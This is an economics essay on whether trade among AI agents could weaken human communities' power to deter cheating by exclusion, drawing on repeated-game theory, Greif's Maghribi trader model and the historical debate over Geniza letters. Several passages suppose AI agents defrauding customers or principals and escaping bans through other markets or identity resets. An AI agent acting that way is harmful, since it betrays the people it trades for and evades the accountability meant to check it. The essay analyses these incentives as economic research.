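# AI-to-AI economies and the power of human communities to punish by exclusion

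## Why does punishment by exclusion need the excluded to have nowhere to go?

Community enforcement keeps the members of a group honest by having many of them, not only the victim, punish anyone who cheats. The usual punishment is a ban, also called exclusion or ostracism, in which the whole community refuses to trade with someone who has cheated one of its members. Traders have used bans where courts were missing or too slow to help, and some still do. Hajikhameneh and Rubin (2017), in *Exchange in the Absence of Legal Enforcement*, list several cases. Diamond dealers belong to trading clubs that can suspend or expel a member for breaking an agreement, and the news spreads quickly to the other clubs around the world. The Amish shun people who break church rules. The Maghribi traders of the medieval Mediterranean wrote letters warning one another about dishonest agents. Ratings on eBay have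 a similar effect among strangers, since one bad rating may lose a seller the business of many buyers besides the one who left it (Wolitzky, 2022, *Cooperation in Large Societies*).

A ban only deprives a cheat of future trade with the community, so how much it hurts depends on what the cheat can earn elsewhere. AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks and transactions with little human direction, can buy from and sell to one another. If that trade grows large, an agent banned by human customers might earn enough from other agents to keep operating, and the threat of a ban might no longer deter it from cheating. Judging how likely this is requires the theory of repeated trade, which economists developed for human merchants, workers and borrowers.

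### The temptation and the loss

In most trades, either the seller ships and waits for payment or the buyer pays and waits for the goods, so whoever moves second can keep both the goods and the money. If the two will never meet again and nobody else finds out, the second mover has no selfish reason to be honest. Repeated trade gives him one, because cheating today may lose him future trade.

Traders value income from future trade less than money in hand. Economists express this with a discount factor, δ, the weight that a trader puts on income one period ahead. It reflects both impatience and the chance that the business will end before the next period. With δ = 0.9, an income of 1 in the next period is worth 0.9 today, and the same income a period later is worth 0.81. An income of 1 in every future period is worth δ/(1−δ), which is 9 in this example.

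Now let g be the one-time gain from cheating, v the trader's income per period while he is in good standing, and u his outside option, meaning what he can earn per period if he no longer trades with the community. Honesty pays if

g ≤ [δ/(1−δ)] (v − u).

The right-hand side is the loss from exclusion, which is earnings in good standing minus the outside option, summed over the future with later income discounted. Wolitzky derives the same inequality for repeated games in which a breach permanently ends cooperation, with u as the payoff after cooperation ends.

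How much a cheat loses depends on who punishes him. Under bilateral punishment only the victim stops trading with him, while under multilateral punishment the whole community does. Suppose a trader with a discount factor of 0.9 has ten partners, each worth 1 per period to him, and can gain 30 by cheating one of them. If only the victim stops trading with him, he loses 9 in present value, so he cheats. If all ten stop, he loses 90, so he stays honest.

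The second calculation assumes that the banned trader earns nothing afterwards. If he can instead replace six of his ten partners in another market, whose members do not know or do not care what he did, his outside option is 6, the loss falls to 9 × 4 = 36, and the ban still deters him. If he can replace seven, the loss is 27, which is less than 30, and the ban fails. The ban stops deterring him once his outside option, u, rises above about 6.67.

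The trader who can replace six partners keeps 60 per cent of his income after the ban. He may live comfortably on that, but the threat of the ban still works on him because he would have been better off honest. Deterrence depends on the income lost, so evidence that banned traders stay in business does not by itself show that bans have stopped working. Punishment by exclusion therefore requires that the excluded have nowhere nearly as good to go, which is a weaker condition than having nowhere to go at all. Hajikhameneh and Rubin make the parallel point about reputation between two parties, which they expect to work when few outside options yield similar returns.

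The more a trader can gain by cheating, the worse his alternative must be for the ban to deter him. If he could gain 80 instead of 30, the threshold would drop from 6.67 to 1.11, and a market that replaced two of his ten partners would defeat the ban. Impatience also lowers the threshold, to 2.5 with δ = 0.8 and the original gain of 30. A growing outside market should therefore defeat bans first where frauds are large and traders are impatient, long before it could support most of the community's members.

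### What the simple condition leaves out

The ten-partner example favours the ban by assuming that the trader has the chance to cheat only one partner at a time. Wolitzky recalls a result by the economists Bernheim and Whinston on firms that meet in several markets at once. Applied here, it implies that a trader who can cheat all ten partners in the same period stands to gain 300 and lose 90. That is the same ratio as 30 to 9 with a single partner, so punishing together adds nothing to punishing separately. Multilateral punishment helps when the opportunities arrive in sequence and news of the first offence reaches the other partners before the trader can cheat again. Where news is slow, the trader can keep cheating partners who have not yet heard, and those later gains belong on the temptation side of the inequality.

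The quantities g and v are also linked. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent whose good record brings it more business. This raises both sides of the inequality, because the agent has more future income to protect but also holds more of other people's money at any moment. In the model, the agent can take a fraction of that money and start again from a worse position.

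The outside option needs the most care, because a banned trader usually has to search for new partners and seldom has a steady wage waiting in the next town. In *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, Ghosh and Ray (2023) treat the outside option as the value of starting over with a new partner, whom the trader finds with some probability each period. The higher that probability, the less cooperation partners can sustain, and if a new partner is always available, they can sustain none from the start of a relationship. Applied to the ten-partner example, their formula gives a rather low limit. If the banned trader earns nothing while searching but then finds a full set of ten new partners, the 30 is worth taking whenever the chance of finding them exceeds one in six per period. The economic historian Avner Greif built his model of merchants' wages on the labour-market equivalent,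 the rehiring chance, which is the probability that an agent out of work finds a new employer in a given period.

A cheat may also return under a new name to the community that banned him, which is called an identity reset. Wolitzky notes that where new names are easy to get, a community can never push an established trader's income below a newcomer's, so u is at least what newcomers earn. Communities can lower that figure by making newcomers trade on poor terms for a while, though this also hurts honest newcomers.

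### Banning one cheat or infecting the market

Bans require people to know whom they are dealing with. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Michihiro Kandori, 1992) and *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) examine whether a community could stay honest without that knowledge. Their answer involves a form of enforcement very different from a ban, but the two are easy to confuse because both are called "community enforcement."

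*Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) sets out the common model. In every period, members of a fixed population are randomly paired to play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Each player gets 1 if both are honest and 0 if both cheat. A player who cheats an honest partner gets 1 + g, and the partner loses l. Players see only what happens in their own matches and cannot identify their partners before or after a match.

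Kandori's players are honest until they meet a cheat, and then they cheat everyone they meet. Each victim cheats later partners, who do the same, so cheating spreads until it comes back to the player who started it. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) explain that players learn that somebody has cheated by being cheated. Players who are patient enough will therefore not cheat first.

Players also may not want to continue the punishment. A player who meets a single cheat early on will guess that almost everyone else is still honest, and may prefer not to retaliate so that cooperation lasts a little longer. Kandori avoids this problem by assuming that l, the loss from being honest with a cheat, is large, but Pei remarks that l has to become implausibly large as the population grows. A single defection also ends cooperation permanently.

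Ellison softened the punishment by allowing it to end at random. After each period, everyone sees a public random number. When it signals an amnesty, which happens with some probability, all players return to honesty. The probability can be set so that an honest player is only just unwilling to start an infection. A player who has already met a cheat then has less reason to stay honest, because infecting one more person makes little difference once others are infected. Ellison proved that this sustains honesty for any values of g and l if players are patient enough, that it can work without the public random number, and that it survives small rates of accidental cheating.

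Contagion fails to sustain cooperation in large populations when some players always cheat. Wolitzky describes his work with Takuo Sugaya, in which each player has a small fixed probability of being such a cheat. In a large enough population, the average payoff falls almost to the level of universal cheating, however patient the others are, because one more cheat among many barely changes what anyone sees. Ghosh and Ray also doubt that contagion could support trade in large anonymous populations, though they allow that it may in small or local ones. The contagion models are better read as showing how little information cooperation can need under ideal conditions than as descriptions of real markets.

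A targeted ban needs much more information and does far less damage. A second result in Kandori's paper comes closer to such a ban. Each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community revises the labels by a fixed rule. In *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, Ali and Miller (2020) study what they call permanent ostracism, where a trader who learns that Bob has cheated stops dealing with Bob but keeps trading with everyone else. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, associate exclusion with small groups whose members can observe each other's conduct, and contagion with large groups where information about the past is poor. Ratings and registers have since extended exclusion to very large markets.

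Ostracism depends on reports of who has cheated, but Ali and Miller find that traders may have reason not to make them. If both buyers and sellers can gain by cheating, a buyer who reports that others have cheated also reveals that fewer people remain in good standing to punish him, and his partner will trust him less. He does better to keep quiet and cheat. Permanent ostracism then supports no more trade than bilateral punishment does, so a cheater in the ten-partner example loses 9, not 90. If buyers pay first and only sellers can cheat, buyers lose nothing by telling the truth, and the ban works fully again.

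Outside partners matter under both contagion and bans, but the contagion models leave them out. In Kandori's and Ellison's models, players must meet another member of the same population in every period, and they earn 0 once the infection is complete. If a second market pays u, the player who started the infection can leave when it reaches him, and so can the innocent players he has ruined. Under a ban, the honest members keep trading with each other, so v is unchanged and only the cheat has any use for the second market. The inequality g ≤ [δ/(1−δ)](v − u) is therefore a good guide to bans in particular, and u is the term in it that trade among AI agents could change.

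### The question for AI agents

An AI agent usually acts for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it trades. The principal receives the income, and also bears the loss from exclusion if others can connect the two. Gatta and colleagues worry about agents whose names others cannot trace to an accountable person and which cost little to replace.

Exclusion can also be milder than a permanent ban. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes soft exclusion from hard exclusion. In soft exclusion, a platform limits an offending agent to certain trading partners or to a probationary pool. In hard exclusion, it removes the agent for a fixed time. In the ten-partner example, an agent with no other market loses more than 30 from a four-period removal, which is enough to deter it. If another market replaces six of the ten partners, the removal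 must last 18 periods to deter it.

An AI-to-AI economy is a set of markets in which most buyers and sellers are AI agents. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe something close to it, which they call a "sandbox economy", and use "permeability" for how far it and the human economy affect each other. They expect present trends to produce a very large, highly permeable sandbox economy that nobody planned. Permeability could help a ban, because human customers' complaints can reach AI traders, or hurt it, because a principal can bring money earned from AI traders back to spend among humans.

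Such an economy would weaken human bans only if several conditions hold together. AI agents must trade with each other enough to replace much of what a banned agent earned from humans. They are fairly clearly able to trade. In the experiments of *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents with limited resources and a need for energy to keep running produced and exchanged goods without any explicit economic instructions. But experiments in artificial environments cannot settle how large real trade would be.

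Those AI agents must also be willing to deal with one that humans have banned. They may refuse because they read the same ratings or act for principals who would rather avoid a known cheat. The banned agent must be able to get what it needs to operate, such as computing power, either without human sellers or through an intermediary in good standing that trades on its behalf. Tomašev and colleagues think that an agent economy fully sealed off from the human one would have no value, so some dealings with humans will probably remain.

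A weakness in any one of these conditions lowers u. Suppose AI customers could replace eight of the banned agent's ten human partners, more than enough to defeat the ban. If a quarter of those AI customers refuse to deal with the agent, its outside option falls to 6, below the threshold of 6.67, and the agent no longer gains by cheating. The same happens if all of them accept the agent but an intermediary charges it 1.5 per period for computing power that it cannot buy under its own name.

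## What does it cost to keep an agent honest when a cheat can find other work?

The trader with ten partners earned a fixed income while in good standing, so a better outside market could only make cheating more attractive to him. A community can also respond by paying more, which gives an agent more to lose and can restore the deterrence that outside work took away. But higher wages make hiring more expensive, and at some point it stops being worthwhile.

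Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, built a model to explain how eleventh-century Maghribi traders could trust overseas agents with their goods. The model gives the wage needed to keep an agent honest. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, deny that these merchants relied on collective ostracism, but the model's logic holds whoever is right about the history.

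### The lowest honest wage

The model has M merchants and a larger number, A, of agents. A merchant can employ one agent at a time, and an agent can serve one merchant. A merchant who works alone earns κ per period. If he hires an honest agent, they produce γ together, from which the agent gets a wage W. The agent holds the merchant's goods, so he can cheat and gain α. An agent without a job earns a reservation income, w̄.

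Even a satisfied merchant has to part with his agent with probability τ in each period, for example because a war closes the route. An unemployed agent is rehired with probability h_h per period if he was honest in his last job, and h_c if he cheated.

Greif assumes that γ − κ, the value of hiring to a merchant before he pays the wage, lies between w̄, what the agent could earn on his own, and α, what the agent could steal. Hiring is therefore worthwhile, but the merchant cannot afford a wage as high as α, so only the prospect of future work can keep the agent honest.

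Let V be the value to an agent of holding a job and doing it honestly, with all later income discounted. Let U_h be the value of being out of work with a clean record, and U_c the value of being out of work after cheating. Then

V = W + δ(1−τ)V + δτU_h

U_h = h_h V + (1−h_h)(w̄ + δ²U_h)

U_c = h_c V + (1−h_c)(w̄ + δ²U_c).

An employed agent receives W and then either keeps his job or loses it through no fault of his own. An unemployed agent either finds a job at once or collects w̄ and tries again later. The squared δ comes from the version in Greif's 2006 book and in effect means that a failed search takes up two periods. *Enforcing cooperation among medieval merchants* (Harbord 2006) uses a single δ, which is the more natural reading of "per period". The choice of δ or δ² changes the numbers but not their order.

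Solving the last two equations gives

U_h = H_h V + P_h w̄ and U_c = H_c V + P_c w̄,

where H_i = h_i/(1−δ²(1−h_i)) and P_i = (1−h_i)/(1−δ²(1−h_i)), with i standing for h or c. H_c measures how much of a job's value a cheat can expect to recover by finding another one. With T = 1−δ(1−τ), the first equation becomes

(T − δτH_h)V = W + δτP_h w̄.

An agent who cheats gets α now and is out of work from the next period, so he stays honest if V ≥ α + δU_c. Substituting for U_c turns this into

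V ≥ (α + δP_c w̄)/(1 − δH_c).

The lowest wage that satisfies the condition is

W* = (T − δτH_h)(α + δP_c w̄)/(1 − δH_c) − δτP_h w̄.

The formula in Greif (2002), a draft of the book, also multiplies the last term by T − δτH_h, apparently because of a misplaced bracket. Harbord's version has that term outside the bracket, which matches the algebra.

According to Proposition 3.1 in Greif's book, the wage W* must rise if agents can steal more, if honest agents lose their jobs more often, if agents can earn more outside the job, or if cheats can get rehired more easily. It can fall if agents are more patient or if honest agents find new work more easily.

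### Outside income and outside jobs

Suppose there are ten merchants and twelve agents, and τ = 0.2. In a typical period, two merchants lose their agents, so four agents are looking for two jobs, and an honest agent has a 0.5 chance of being rehired. Let δ = 0.9 and α = 5. The table gives the lowest honest wage in three situations.

| What awaits a cheat | w̄ | h_c | W* if a failed search costs two periods | W* if it costs one, as in Harbord |
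|---|---|---|---|---|
| No job and no other income | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| No job, but some income elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.47 |
| The same chance of a job as anyone else | 0 | 0.5 | 2.64 | 3.20 |

An outside market can therefore raise the cost of keeping an agent honest in two ways, which differ a good deal in strength. It may give a banned agent an income, which raises w̄, or another position of trust, which raises h_c. For an AI agent, w̄ might come from small jobs in which customers pay on delivery and risk nothing, while h_c would be the chance that someone again trusts it with money or goods.

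Rehiring does more damage because it gives the cheat back what the ban took away. With h_c = 0.5, a cheat who loses his job keeps about 76 per cent of its value, after discounting. The other 24 per cent must be worth at least 5 to deter him, so the whole job must be worth about 20.5. If nobody rehires cheats and w̄ is 0, a job worth 5 is enough. Even a 0.14 chance per period of finding a new employer makes a cheat as expensive to deter as a steady outside income of 1 would.

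The extra income is also less harmful because honest agents receive it too. An agent who loses his job through a forced separation lives on w̄ until he finds another, so a higher w̄ makes an honest career slightly more attractive. The last term of the formula captures this effect, which is too small to cancel the rise in what a cheat can earn.

Outside employers who check records would lower the cost of honesty. If they refused cheats and their demand raised honest agents' chance of being rehired from 0.5 to 0.8, the wage needed to keep an agent honest would fall from 0.64 to 0.54, because a clean record would be worth more. If they hired honest agents and cheats alike, so that both had a rehiring chance of 0.8, the wage would rise to 3.84. We can therefore tell little about how an outside market affects bans from its size unless we also know whom its members will hire.

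### Damage that appears as lost trade

Suppose a merchant and an agent produce 6 together and the merchant could produce 4 alone, so hiring the agent is worth 2 before wages. If cheats have no outside work, the merchant pays a wage of 0.64 and gains 1.36. If cheats have an outside income of 1, he pays 1.10 and gains 0.90. But if cheats find jobs as easily as anyone else, he would have to pay 2.64, so he works alone. In this example, trade ends once h_c exceeds about 0.37.

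Nobody cheats in any of these cases, because merchants foresee which agents they could not trust and do not hire them. A survey would therefore find no fraud either before or after the outside market arrived. The damage would appear first as higher pay for trusted agents and then as fewer transactions. Human customers of AI agents might likewise stop prepaying, or stop delegating purchases above a certain size, and the measured rate of cheating might even fall.

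Unemployment benefits have a similar effect in Shapiro and Stiglitz's (1984) theory of labour markets. Employers who cannot watch their workers all the time rely on the threat of dismissal, and benefits weaken that threat. Firms then have to pay more to keep people working, and they employ fewer of them. When the alternative to a job improves, the harm falls largely on people who would have worked honestly but now cannot find an employer.

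Real communities would probably see some cheating as well. The model assumes that merchants know α, w̄ and h_c and adjust wages at once. If an outside market grew and merchants were slow to notice, they would keep paying the old wage, and agents it no longer kept honest would cheat until the merchants raised it.

### Why merchants who lost nothing join the boycott

So far h_c has been a given number, but it depends on what merchants choose. Greif's Proposition 3.2 explains why a merchant would refuse to hire a cheat who has never harmed him. The merchant might otherwise be glad to hire the cheat, particularly if other merchants' refusals have left the cheat with few options.

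A known cheat costs more to keep honest. An honest agent who loses his job through a forced separation can expect to find another soon if he has behaved well, but a known cheat will find no other employer however well he behaves now. He therefore gains less from being honest in his present job, and the merchant must make up the difference in wages. In the example with no outside income, the wage needed to keep an agent honest is 0.64 for an honest agent and 1.40 for a known cheat. Each merchant prefers an agent with a clean record because he expects the other merchants to do the same.

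Greif showed that the boycott can work even if merchants don't assume that cheats have bad characters and will cheat again. That assumption would give every merchant an obvious reason to avoid cheats, but he thought that the evidence on the Maghribis did not support it. Merchants in the model also don't punish colleagues who break the boycott. Where people do take a past fraud as a sign of future ones, bans are more robust than the model implies.

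Under Harbord's timing, the difference between the two wages is δτH_h(α − w̄), where H_h also uses a single δ. The preference for clean records therefore weakens as outside income approaches the gain from cheating. It also disappears if τ is 0, because agents who never lose a job by accident don't need a good reputation with other employers. Greif recognised that the boycott would then rest on a "knife-edge", with merchants refusing cheats only because they were indifferent between the two kinds of agent.

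Outside employers weaken this preference too. Suppose they give cheats a rehiring chance of 0.2, however those agents behave in their next jobs. The wage for an honest agent rises to 1.32 and the wage for a known cheat to 1.82, so the gap shrinks from 0.76 to 0.50. A merchant who finds a cheat unusually skilled, or who urgently needs an agent, now has less reason to turn the cheat down. Hiring the cheat raises h_c further, which gives the next merchant even less reason to refuse one.

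Greif's argument also depends on there being enough honest agents. If merchants looking for agents outnumber the honest agents looking for work, some merchants must hire a cheat or work alone. At a wage of 1.40, a merchant for whom hiring is worth 2 would hire the cheat. Harbord notes that the boycott cannot sustain itself once too many agents have bad records.

### Whether the victim will dismiss the cheat

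Harbord found a different weakness in the model. Proposition 3.2 explains why other merchants avoid a known cheat, but the only witness who can expose him may be the merchant he cheated. That merchant has already lost his goods, and in the model he has learned nothing about the agent's character. If he says nothing, the agent still has a clean record to protect and will be honest from then on at the usual wage. The merchant therefore does better to keep him if finding a replacement costs anything at all. Agents foresee this and cheat, so merchants never hire them.

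The difficulty goes away if everyone can see the cheating, because the other merchants will then shun the agent whatever the victim does. Harbord doubts that the Maghribis could observe one another's agents so well, because their letters show that they kept some business secret and had to tell each other about misconduct. As a remedy, he proposes that merchants shun a cheat only until the cheat compensates his victim. The victim then has a reason to dismiss and denounce a cheat who refuses to pay. In Harbord's model, this supports the same wage, W*, and so the same amount of trade.

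A victim can collect less in this way when the agent has good prospects elsewhere, because the agent then has less need to settle. The most that an agent will pay to keep his job after cheating is α − W*. In the example, this is 4.36 when cheats cannot find other work and 2.36 when they can find jobs like anyone else.

Compensation also tempts merchants to make false accusations. Harbord assumes that if the community catches a merchant lying, it lets his agent cheat him without punishment for one period. In the example with no outside work, where a merchant and agent produce 6 together, this deters false claims only if the community detects nearly half of them. The Maghribis used witnesses to detect false claims. A rating system for AI agents would need some equivalent if agents had to pay compensation for bad ratings.

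Greif (2006), in *On the Origin of Distinct Institutional Trajectories*, considers merchants who also serve as agents for one another. If such a merchant cheats, the others stop hiring him, and his own agents may cheat him without fear of a boycott. His capital in the community therefore acts as a bond, and he will stay honest for a lower wage than an agent who owns nothing. Without a boycott, the capital only gives him a better income to fall back on, so it takes a higher wage to keep him honest. By the same reasoning, an AI agent whose principal does other business with the community would be safer to hire, but only if the boycott extended to the principal.

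### What patience can and cannot do

Greif's Proposition 3.3 compares bilateral and multilateral punishment when agents are extremely patient (δ approaches 1). Under Harbord's timing, which makes the result easiest to follow, the honest wage falls towards w̄ if no merchant rehires a cheat. An agent who values the distant future almost as much as the present will not risk permanent exclusion, even if the job pays barely more than he could earn elsewhere.

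Under bilateral punishment, other merchants rehire the cheat as readily as anyone else. The wage then approaches

λα + (1−λ)w̄, with λ = h + τ(1−h),

where h is the rehiring chance that honest agents and cheats share. In the example λ is 0.6, so with no outside income the wage is 3 even for perfectly patient agents. In the worst case λ is 1 and the merchant must pay α. This happens if every job ends after one period, or if an agent out of work can always find another job at once.

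For trade to be possible even in the worst case, hiring must therefore be worth at least α under bilateral punishment, but only a little more than w̄ under multilateral punishment. (In one of Greif's two versions of the comparison, the misplaced bracket adds a multiple of w̄ to both thresholds, but the difference between them is the same.) Since Greif assumes that the value of hiring lies between w̄ and α, a boycott can sustain every worthwhile hire if agents are patient enough, while bilateral punishment cannot guarantee any of them.

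The advantage of multilateral punishment in this comparison is the gain from cheating minus outside income (α − w̄), so it shrinks to zero as outside income rises toward α. With α = 5 and no outside income, a boycott could matter for hires worth up to 5. With an outside income of 4, it could matter only for hires worth between 4 and 5. Hires worth less than 4 would not be worth making, since the agent could earn more elsewhere.

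A boycott therefore still has some use when outside income is below α, and with patient agents that income raises wages only by its own amount. Rehiring is harder to overcome, because someone who will soon have another job does not fear exclusion however far ahead he looks. With no outside income, the patient agent's wage rises by 0.6 for every 0.1 added to the cheat's chance of being rehired. Lengthening the horizons of AI agents, for example by tying them to long-lived companies, would make a ban more effective against an agent that could find only casual work elsewhere, but would do much less against one that could soon find another position of trust.

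### Why outsiders might not hire

The Maghribis were not the only merchants in the Mediterranean, so Greif had to explain why an agent they had expelled could not simply work for someone else. His answer begins with two separate coalitions of merchants, each of which boycotts agents who have cheated its own members. Suppose a merchant in coalition K is thinking of hiring an agent from coalition J. If the agent cheats him, will the merchants of J consider that cheating and shun the agent too?

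Let μ be the probability that members of J refuse to rehire an agent who cheated a merchant from K. If they don't refuse, he can find work at home as easily as an honest member, whose chance of being hired is h_h. His overall chance of being rehired is therefore (1−μ)h_h, which is above 0 whenever μ is below 1. In the example, μ = 0.5 gives him a rehiring chance of 0.25, and the wage needed to keep him honest is 1.51, compared with 0.64 for an agent from K. The merchant hires the agent from J only if he is worth almost 0.9 more per period than a local one. Each coalition therefore keeps to its own agents, even though hiring from the other might be more productive.

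Greif gives two reasons to expect a low μ. News travels within each coalition but not easily between them, so the merchants of J may never hear of the offence. They also have reason to ignore accusations from outside. If they believed every stranger, strangers could blackmail their agents, which would make honest service in J worth less and force its merchants to pay more to keep agents honest. The agent may also fear that J's merchants will treat him as disloyal for having worked elsewhere, which further raises the wage needed to keep him honest.

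This argument explains why outsiders avoid agents in good standing, but it applies less well to banned agents. The agent from J was expensive because he could safely return home after cheating. Once J has banned him, he can't, and if K's merchants would not rehire him either, he needs 1.40 to stay honest, the same as any known cheat. That is less than the 1.51 an honest agent from J needs when μ is 0.5. The merchant in K doesn't hire him because local agents are available for 0.64. If the banned agent produces over 0.76 more per period than a local agent, the merchant should hire him. Applied to AI agents, this suggests that bans would hold least well against the most capable ones.

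The separation also fails if merchants in the other group do not boycott cheats. Greif calls such a group individualist, and its merchants hire from the unemployed without regard to their records. In the example, they have to pay their own agents 2.64 to keep them honest, but would have to pay an agent from the boycotting coalition only about 1.70. The lower wage is enough even if the coalition would ignore any offence against them, because the agent does not expect to earn much when he returns home. They therefore have good reason to recruit from the coalition, which raises wages there. Greif expects the coalition's members to resist, for example by treating anyone who has worked outside it as a cheat.

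### What open entry would change

In an open-entry market, any agent can join and any buyer can hire any agent. Such a market would remove the closed membership that the two-coalition argument depends on. Buyers would have no group of familiar agents to prefer, and a banned agent could look for work on the same terms as other newcomers. If buyers also ignored records, h_c would be as high as h_h and the ban would lose most of its deterrent effect.

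Better information between groups would have the opposite effect. If K and J share records and each punishes offences against the other, μ rises to 1 and merchants can safely hire from the other group. The two coalitions become one larger coalition, and an agent who cheats in one is shut out of both. Open entry could therefore make a ban more powerful than the Maghribis' if the groups share records, but without shared records a cheat can find work in the other group. Sharing records helps only if agents can't escape their records by resetting their identities.

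Sharing records does not ensure that anyone uses them. In Greif's individualist group, merchants hire cheats even when they know everyone's history. Each merchant expects the others to hire cheats too, so he sees no difference between the wage needed to keep a cheat honest and the wage needed for any other agent. He therefore won't pay for information about their histories. In a boycotting group, a merchant who does not follow the news has to pay his agents more, so he buys information as long as it costs less than the extra wages. Cheap ratings would make it inexpensive to learn who has cheated, but buyers in a new market would still need a reason to expect one another to refuse cheats.

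With open entry, the outside market must also deter cheating. When α = 5, merchants in a market that ignores records must pay 2.64 to keep an agent honest. If hiring is worth only 2 to them, that market cannot exist, so it offers a banned agent nothing. Greif finds that the problem is even worse if an embezzler can use what he has stolen to set up as a merchant. He concludes that an individualist group needs courts or something like them to limit what agents can take.

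Such protections make an open market viable, but also less attractive to a cheat. Suppose courts, or a system that holds payment until delivery, reduce what an agent can steal in the outside market from 5 to 1. Buyers there then need to pay only 0.53 to keep agents honest, even though they rehire cheats as readily as they hire any other agent. A cheat from the boycotting community can find work with these buyers, but only at that wage, so the community can keep its own agents honest for 1.04. That is more than the 0.64 it paid when cheats had nowhere to go, but well below 2, and its merchants go on hiring.

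## Did medieval boycotts hold when other trading partners existed?

Greif's wage model explains how a boycott could have kept the Maghribis' agents honest, but not whether one did. The Maghribis were Jewish traders from Muslim Sicily, Spain and North Africa west of Egypt. Muslim, Christian and other Jewish merchants traded in the same Mediterranean ports, so an expelled agent could in principle have turned to them. This would make the Maghribis a useful test of whether boycotts hold when the target has other trading partners, but historians disagree over whether the Maghribis used such boycotts at all. Merchant guilds that later boycotted foreign towns left a clearer record of who broke the boycotts and what followed.

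### Letters from a synagogue storeroom

Nearly all the evidence on the Maghribis comes from the Cairo Geniza, a room attached to a synagogue in Fustat, or Old Cairo. People left discarded writings there if they might contain the name of God, and these included many business letters. According to Edwards and Ogilvie, the historian S. D. Goitein estimated that about 1,200 more or less complete letters by Jewish long-distance traders survive from the eleventh to thirteenth centuries. Another specialist, Moshe Gil, published 818 letters and other documents, most of them written by Maghribis and almost all from the eleventh century.

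Very few of these letters describe what happened to a trader after others accused him of cheating. Greif offered five incidents in which a whole group, not only the victim, might have held a trader to account. The one that looks most like a ban concerns Abun ben Zedaka, a trader in Jerusalem. In Greif's telling, word spread in 1055 that Abun had embezzled another Maghribi trader's money, and merchants as far away as Sicily cancelled their agency relations with him. They resumed business only after he compensated the victim.

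Edwards and Ogilvie had Abun's letter translated and printed it in full. Abun wrote it to Hayyim ben Ammar, a merchant in Alexandria whose family came from Palermo. He complained that people in Jerusalem kept bringing up the money he had supposedly taken from a Maghribi, and that gossip had raised his debts to 1,000 dinars. Naharay ben Nissim, the most important Maghribi trader in Fustat, was not answering his letters. But Abun mentioned no cancellations by merchants in Sicily and no compensation. Edwards and Ogilvie found nothing about the affair in his six later letters, and within four years he was doing business with Naharay again.

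In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) restores part of his original account. Hayyim had brothers in Sicily, and Greif finds it hard to believe that he did not tell them. In another letter, Abun wrote that nobody in the region would join him in trade. Jessica Goldberg, a Geniza historian whom both sides cite, concluded that Abun cleared his name but had little success keeping his associates or finding new ones. The two sides also disagree about whether anyone accused him in a law court, because the word he used, *majlis*, can mean any room where people gather.

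Abun does seem to have suffered at the hands of people he had not cheated, but the cancellations in Sicily are inferred from Hayyim's family ties. Greif had also written that the Maghribis generally shunned a cheat until he compensated his victim. His reply does not defend that claim in Abun's case, and neither side has produced a document showing that Abun paid.

In another of the five incidents, people punished a trader differently, by withholding money they owed. Around 1040, Yahya ben Musa, a trader in Tunisia, was in dispute with a merchant in Fustat. He wrote that when a power of attorney against him arrived, people became hostile and withheld money they had owed his late father. Edwards and Ogilvie stress that a legal document set this off and that a judge ended it. Greif stresses that people with no part in the dispute stopped paying, and that several earlier appeals to a court had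 failed to move Yahya. A trader who leaves for another market may be able to replace his customers, but he cannot take with him the money his old community owes him, so withholding it hurts him however good his alternatives are.

One of the letters also suggests that enforcement within the group was weak. Khalluf ben Musa, in Palermo, wrote to his partner in Alexandria that he would never have joined him if he had listened to what people were saying. Greif reads this as regret at having ignored a warning. Edwards and Ogilvie reply that Khalluf did ignore it, so a trader with a bad name could still find a partner among the Maghribis.

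### Courts, outsiders and slow news

Greif's evidence that the Maghribis kept to themselves comes mainly from Naharay's letters, in which only two of the 97 traders mentioned were Muslims. Edwards and Ogilvie cite counterexamples from other letters. One Maghribi merchant, Ibn Awkal, ran his flax trade in the 1020s and 1030s through many Jewish and Muslim agents, and employed a scribe who could write to the Muslims in Arabic script. Another trader described a stock of oil in Sicily that he owned jointly with Muslims and other Jews. Such partnerships were fairly striking because Talmudic law forbade them.

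Greif checked the references in the published version of their article and found between six and ten Muslim agents and partners. The letters used in the article mention at least 550 of the Maghribis' associates, so Muslims made up between 1.1 and 1.8 per cent. In Genoa, by contrast, outsiders sent or carried at least 18 per cent of what merchants sent abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164. Religious hostility does not easily explain the difference, since Jews and Muslims cooperated in many other kinds of business in Egypt. Greif has the stronger argument about how often Maghribis worked with Muslims, though the exact boundary of the group remains uncertain. He admits that it can be hard to tell a Maghribi from another Arabic-speaking Jewish trader, and thinks his theory would hold even if the boycott covered all Arabic-speaking Jewish traders.

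Edwards and Ogilvie also argue that the Maghribis needed boycotts less than Greif supposed, because they could go to court. They registered partnerships with Jewish courts and sued over debts there. Sometimes they turned to Muslim officials, who could send soldiers to make a debtor pay. Greif replies that he never denied that the Maghribis used courts. Among the cases Edwards and Ogilvie cite, he finds at most four disputes between Maghribis over an agent's conduct, none of them heard by a Muslim court. About three-quarters of agency relations were "formal friendships", in which merchants looked after each other's goods without pay. These gave a merchant less legal protection than any other arrangement he could have chosen.

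Greif acknowledges that a small number of lawsuits could mean either that courts were useless or that they deterred agents so well that merchants seldom had to sue. The small number of documented bans is ambiguous in the same way.

Edwards and Ogilvie also doubt that reports of cheating could have reached the whole group in time to matter. Two brothers in Algeria once wrote to a third brother in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Greif replies that not everyone had to know, as long as a merchant could ask about an agent before hiring him.

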